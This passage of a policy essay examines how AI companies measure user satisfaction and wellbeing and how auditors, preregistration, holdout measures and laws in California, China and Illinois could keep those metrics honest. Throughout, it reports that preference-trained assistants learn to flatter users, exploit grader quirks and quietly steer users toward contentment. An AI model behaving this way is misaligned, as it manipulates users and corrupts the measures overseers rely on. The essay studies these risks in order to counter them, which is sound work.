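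Most of these distortions have partial remedies. The company could contact a random sample of users, including those who left, and pay them to reply. It could vary the date and wording of the survey and have people grade some of the answers. Anderson and colleagues recommend first using follow-ups to evaluate assistants, and training on them only where researchers have validated the measure.

### Who decides what is good for the user?

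One objection is that ordinary preference training is already the right default. Most people find the assistants it produces pleasant and easy to use, whereas an assistant concerned with their long-term good might drive them away by lecturing them. Anderson and colleagues reply that they want to add an option, not replace the default. This answers the objection but limits what the proposal can achieve. Users who reward validation most eagerly are probably the least likely to switch on a mode that challenges them, so the people whom Williams and colleagues' models learned to exploit would mostly stay with the ordinary assistant.

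Others would change the product instead of the training, for instance by adding reminders to take a break. This is faster and easier to govern. Anderson and colleagues consider it useful but insufficient, because such features would constantly work against a model trained to please. That seems right for sycophancy, which is in the replies themselves, but a reminder may be enough for someone who has lost track of time.

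Privacy is a harder problem. Following users for weeks could become a pretext for surveillance, and the results may be too sparse and noisy to justify it. Anderson and colleagues agree that measurement must protect privacy and propose collecting as little data as possible, only from volunteers. They add that companies already optimise for engagement, which can also shape people's lives, and that nobody audits this. But collecting less data makes it harder to learn which replies helped. To do that, a company has to link a person's later answers to conversations about their marriage or health, and keep those conversations until the answers arrive. Relying on volunteers also makes the sample less representative.

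Many people will find it paternalistic for an assistant to judge what is good for them. Anderson and colleagues answer that users would choose the mode, see reasons for any disagreement, and remain free to ignore it or switch back. They concede that this doesn't remove all paternalism, because a company can still steer people through its default settings and the names it gives the modes. These protections work well when the assistant disagrees openly, but less well when it influences users without their noticing. A model rewarded for low regret might learn to talk people into being content with whatever they chose, and users who didn't notice this couldn't choose to ignore it.

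The course-choice example in ImpactBench raises the same difficulty. A learner who has asked for a recommendation and faces a deadline may be better off with a clear answer than with another invitation to reflect. The experts don't always agree about such cases either. MIT Media Lab reports that agreement among its outside reviewers ranged from 0.12 to 0.54 across the criteria, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

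This reflects a dispute about what a good life is. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) recommends a measure with six parts: happiness and life satisfaction, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. Someone who leaves a well-paid job to care for his mother may gain meaning and better relationships but lose financial security, so whether the assistant gave him good advice depends on how the parts are weighted. Culture matters too. Andalib Samandari, who helped develop HumaneBench, told Rumage that its principles are one view of what being humane means and that people elsewhere may want something different. The same words can also help one person and harm another. In *The measurement problem we can't ignore*, humanetech contrasts validating someone who is grieving with validating someone's anxious misreading of a relationship.

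Anderson and colleagues say their proposal doesn't depend on any one philosophy, because it only requires people to accept that immediate satisfaction is an incomplete guide. That justifies measuring later outcomes but isn't enough to choose among them. A company could let each user set the goal, which would work in many cases, such as learning a language or finding a job. It wouldn't work when the goal is itself harmful, such as reaching a dangerously low weight, or when the user succeeds at someone else's expense. Anderson and colleagues would add limits on harm to other people, but a survey sent only to the user is unlikely to detect such harm.

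## What could keep the controller of a metric honest?

Even if an AI company had a good survey of users' wellbeing, it would decide who receives the survey and which results to publish. National statistics offices face similar pressure from their governments and have developed rules to resist it. An AI company could adopt many of these rules voluntarily, but the strongest ones need an outsider with legal powers. The new American and Chinese rules on AI give outsiders little access to satisfaction, engagement or wellbeing metrics.

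### Several indicators in place of one

Frey and Gallus recommend that governments publish many indicators, such as income, unemployment and inflation, instead of one happiness index. Politicians find it harder to manipulate many figures than one, and observers can more easily spot a distorted figure when it doesn't match the others. An AI company could publish its satisfaction score next to the shares of users who finish their task, complain or leave. If it then surveyed only the users who stayed, the satisfaction score would rise while the share who left stayed the same, and readers could see that something was wrong.

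This works less well if the indicators share a flaw. Suppose each one equals the true benefit plus an error with a variance of 1, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The error in the average of *k* indicators then has a variance of

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}$$

If ten indicators have independent errors, averaging them cuts the error variance from 1 to 0.1. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging cuts the variance only to 0.64, and adding five more indicators of the same kind lowers it to 0.63. Adding one properly weighted indicator with an independent error to the original ten would lower it to 0.39. Flattery can raise ratings, preference votes and return rates together, so a company that already tracks all three would probably learn more from asking users a month later how things turned out than from counting another kind of click.

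More indicators also give the company more results to choose from. If it tracks 20, and each has an independent 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. To protect readers from selective reporting, the company must publish the same full list every time.

### Withholding a measure from training

A developer can keep one measure, such as clinicians' grades on a hidden set of conversations, out of the training rewards. This exposes a model that has only learned the quirks of its usual grader, because exploiting them won't raise its score on the separate measure.

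A hidden measure gradually stops protecting against gaming if managers use it to choose between versions. If a company builds 20 harmful versions and each has a 10% chance of passing the hidden test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 88%. The company therefore needs to limit the number of attempts, record them all and replace the questions regularly. Hiding a badly chosen measure also doesn't fix it, so a hidden satisfaction survey would still reward flattery.

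### Fixing definitions before the results are in

Medicine has had a similar problem with researchers choosing favourable results. In a 2015 study, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Registration stopped researchers from picking the main outcome after seeing the data. It may not explain the whole drop, because standard treatment had also improved, leaving less room for new drugs to help.

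Somebody has to check that researchers keep to what they registered. A team led by Ben Goldacre at Oxford compared 67 trials in leading medical journals with their original plans. Only nine had reported their outcomes properly. In total, researchers left out 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without saying so.

An AI company could register in advance which users count, when it will survey them, the exact questions, the grader, the weights and the number of versions it will test. That would stop it from dropping conversations that hurt its score or adjusting the weights after seeing the results. It wouldn't stop the company from choosing a definition of the metric that makes it look good, or a model from learning to win approval even when the definition is fair.

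When a company has to change its method, it can publish revisions. For example, a psychosis detector that raises fewer false alarms will flag fewer users even if nobody's health has changed. If the company ran the old and new detectors on the same week's conversations and published both counts, readers would see how much of the drop came from the new detector. Revisions don't reveal errors that the old and new methods share. Critics can also use revisions against the publisher, as Trump did when he dismissed the head of the US statistics bureau after a large one.

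### Giving people a veto over scores

A tester can notice that a model is fawning before anyone has a way to measure it. After April 2025, OpenAI promised to let such concerns block a launch even when A/B results are good, but it left the decision with its managers. A stronger arrangement would give the veto to someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on releases. That person would have to explain each refusal in writing, and the company would report any refusal its leadership overruled.

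A veto helps when a favourable score hides a problem that people can recognise. It doesn't protect against a doctored survey, and testers can miss harm that appears only in a small group of users or after many weeks. Testers may also enjoy flattery. This is partly why their written reasons matter, as they let others tell a serious warning from a matter of taste.

### Letting outsiders see the data

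Researchers with access to a company's records could recalculate a score and find users the company had left out. But if the company can choose whether to grant access, it can favour friendly researchers or refuse awkward questions. Transluce's tests and the trial by OpenAI and MIT both relied on companies' cooperation.

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a legal right to request data they need from very large online services to study serious risks to society, including risks to mental wellbeing. The services must also pay for an independent audit every year. ChatGPT was designated as one of these services in August 2026, and the rules will soon apply to it, so they may cover its engagement data before any American law does. But researchers can't use this right to find out how people fared after following ChatGPT's advice if OpenAI hasn't asked them.

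An outside body could survey users under rules like those for official statistics. The United Nations Statistical Commission adopted its Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics in 1994, and the General Assembly endorsed them in 2014. Under these principles, statistical agencies choose their methods according to "strictly professional considerations" and explain them publicly. They keep information about individuals confidential and use it only for statistics, and they may comment when someone misuses their figures.

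The principles have no enforcement mechanism, and Argentina's government interfered with its inflation index 13 years after the UN adopted them. Outside pressure had more effect. The International Monetary Fund censured Argentina in 2013 for inaccurate data and lifted the censure in 2016, after a new government had rebuilt the index.

An equivalent office for AI assistants would need a random sample from each company's full list of users, including former users, and would need to know which version each person had used and for how long. If it surveyed 10,000 users of one assistant, the margin of error for the whole sample would be about one percentage point. But a vulnerable group making up 2% of users would contribute only 200 people, with a margin of about seven points. The office would therefore have to survey extra people from such groups, which requires some information about who belongs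 to them.

The cost would be minor for the largest companies. If the office surveyed 10,000 people four times a year, paid them $30 each time and employed 50 staff at $200,000 each, it would cost $11.2 million a year, about 0.02% of OpenAI's annual revenue. A levy could fund the office, so that no company chose or paid its own examiner. Illinois's new AI safety law is a small precedent, since the state may divide the cost of administering it among large developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

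The office would also need legal powers to demand data, inspect how companies calculated their own figures, and publish results without their permission. Its head would need a fixed term and protection from dismissal over unwelcome results. This would make it much harder to manipulate samples, definitions and published results. The office couldn't stop a model from learning to flatter, but a follow-up survey could show that flattered users were no better off.

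### Do the current rules reach these metrics?

| Rule or promise | Status in December 2026 | Satisfaction | Engagement | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | In force; annual reports start in July 2027 | No | No | Only a count of crisis referrals |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Orders issued in September 2025 | Complaints and some research | Yes, in detail | Companies' own studies of harm |
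| China's measures | In force since July 2026 | No | Time spent and number of users | Emergencies, but no wellbeing score |
| Illinois audit law | In force from January 2027; audits from 2028 | No | No | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December | Nothing announced | Nothing announced | Nothing announced |

California came close to a stronger law. Earlier versions of the bill, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025), required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals. They also required regular outside audits, with a public summary in later drafts. A California Assembly committee analysis lists child psychiatrists among the supporters and technology trade groups among the opponents. Legislators removed the reasonable-steps and audit requirements before passing the bill. The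 audits would have checked compliance with the bill, not necessarily whether a company's satisfaction score was accurate.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) mostly requires warnings and a procedure for handling suicidal users. Every three hours, companies must by default remind users they know are minors to take a break. From July 2027, companies must report how often they referred users to crisis services and describe their procedures. The report may contain only the items listed in the law, so the state can't use it to ask for return rates or user surveys. Someone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, and a lawsuit might reveal such figures.

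The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has asked for far more. It sent orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, using its power to conduct studies that it says have no specific law enforcement purpose. Its *Order to File a Special Report* defines an AI companion broadly enough to include assistants that give advice. The order demands monthly figures for active users, chat sessions and minutes of use, with the median and the 75th and 95th percentiles for sessions and minutes. The higher percentiles can reveal a small group of very heavy users that an average would hide.

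The FTC also asked how each company defines a session. If a company starts a new session after ten minutes of silence instead of an hour, the same chats count as more, shorter sessions. Companies must describe their plans to make chats longer or more frequent, and any link they have found between engagement and revenue. They must also hand over A/B tests and other research on engagement or harm, warnings from employees, and their reasons for rejecting protective measures. This information is close to what an investigator would need to distinguish an honest mistake from deliberate manipulation.

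But the order is part of a single study, and it doesn't restrict how companies use engagement or require them to start measuring wellbeing. The FTC can report confidential business information only in aggregated or anonymous form, so the public may never learn which company knew what. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that a separate FTC investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others concerns potential risks to consumers, but that the agency has declined to give details.

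China regulates the goals of human-like AI services as well as their output. Providers may not make dependence, addiction or the replacement of human company a goal, according to a law firm's Japanese translation of the full rules (City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026). They also may not pander to users excessively in ways that make them dependent and damage their relationships. When a user asks to leave, the chatbot must end the conversation. Providers must assess the safety of their service before launch, and again when it reaches a million registered or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment covers how much time users spend on the service and goes to provincial regulators, who may inspect the company.

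A legal scholar quoted in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) expects the measures to turn companies away from maximising engagement. They may, but they set no test for distinguishing that goal from usefulness, so a company that trains on return rates can say it is aiming for usefulness. The measures also don't require the company to publish its assessment. A company near the user threshold has a reason to define active users more narrowly for the regulator than for investors.

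Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the maximum fine under China's rules at about $30,000, although authorities can also order a company to stop the service. The rules exclude work assistants and question-answering services that don't offer continuing emotional interaction. That boundary may be hard to apply. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, argues that separating companions from other chatbots makes little sense for policy, because people also use general assistants for company.

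Illinois will be the first American state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, but only for catastrophic risks. These involve a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped to create a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. Harm from flattery to thousands of people in separate conversations would almost certainly fall outside this definition. The bill text from the Illinois General Assembly also lets each developer describe its own thresholds and precautions, so auditors will partly be checking a company against standards it wrote itself.

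Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would apply more directly to chatbots. As introduced, it would require large chatbot providers to publish child protection plans, but its summary mentions audits only for large frontier developers.

The White House accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary promises. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before the standards are settled. It is also unclear whether the auditors will examine user metrics. JCOTS concluded that voluntary commitments did little to reduce the harms of social media,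 which is a reason not to rely on this accord alone.

### Can a company's own auditor be independent?

Developers in Illinois will hire their own auditors. According to Levi and colleagues, the law requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and explain each failure to comply. The developer must also publish a redacted copy of the report. Even with these protections, an auditor may go easy on a client in the hope of being hired again next year.

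Esther Duflo and colleagues tested ways to make auditors more honest in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired the auditors who measured their pollution. Auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when true emissions were higher. For about half of the 473 factories in the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and remeasured some of the emissions. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors under these rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers tested these changes together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered most.

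Credit ratings also seem to depend on who pays for them. When the rating agency Standard & Poor's charged investors and Moody's charged the companies it rated, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings. In 1974, Standard & Poor's also began charging the companies it rated, and the difference then disappeared.

Someone auditing an AI company can repeat a calculation as reliably as an inspector can remeasure smoke, and would probably notice if the company had left out some of its users. But whether the survey measures wellbeing is a matter of judgement, so a lenient auditor has more room to please the client. Assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally would therefore be at least as useful for AI audits as it was in Gujarat.

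### Cost and privacy

Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce a patchwork of rules that burdens companies without protecting children. She prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. The cost of an audit that OpenAI could easily afford could ruin a new competitor. Illinois limits its audits to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a law on user metrics could do the same.

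States can also copy one another's definitions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as an emerging common model. JCOTS and Ambrose both want more transparency, and JCOTS argues that legislators must require it because companies hold most of the information.

Privacy limits what outsiders can check, because they would have to link people's survey answers to their conversations. China's measures forbid companies from giving chat data to third parties without the user's explicit consent or a legal basis. A statistical office could work within such a rule by surveying volunteers and analysing their chats on secure computers that prevent anyone from copying the text. Volunteers may differ from other users, but the company could supply totals for age and time spent to show part of the difference.

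Having no follow-up would protect privacy better, but it would miss slow harms. Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats* argues that these harms develop over weeks or months, and that users often can't report them at the time. Current safety tests check for forbidden statements and don't measure these effects.

### New targets and official values

Companies can also game figures that the law requires them to report. A company in California could raise its count of crisis referrals by showing a hotline number to everyone who mentions death, or lower it by using a less sensitive detector, without helping anyone in danger. The law sets no target for the count, so companies have less reason to manipulate it, but journalists and investors may still use it to compare them. A regulator could reduce the pressure by treating an unusual figure as a reason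 to inspect the company, without tying a fine or reward to the figure. The regulator could also vary some survey questions from year to year, although this would make trends harder to follow.

Government control over wellbeing is a more serious objection. In China, the assessment that covers time spent also covers training data, which must conform to "socialist core values". A government with that power could treat agreement with its views as a sign of a healthy service. Frey and Gallus object even to democratic governments maximising their citizens' happiness, because this imposes a supposedly correct policy from above and undermines debate between people who want different things.

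A statistical office could avoid some of this by reporting loneliness, regret and progress towards users' own goals separately, without combining them into one score or telling companies which to raise. Universities and rival pollsters could publish other measures. Choosing the questions would still involve value judgments, but people could see those judgments and dispute them.

A government could also leave wellbeing undefined and have auditors check only whether a company calculated its published scores by the method it announced. The auditors would catch a company that left out a group of users or changed the grader without disclosing it, but they would have to approve a correctly calculated satisfaction score that had risen because the assistant flattered users.
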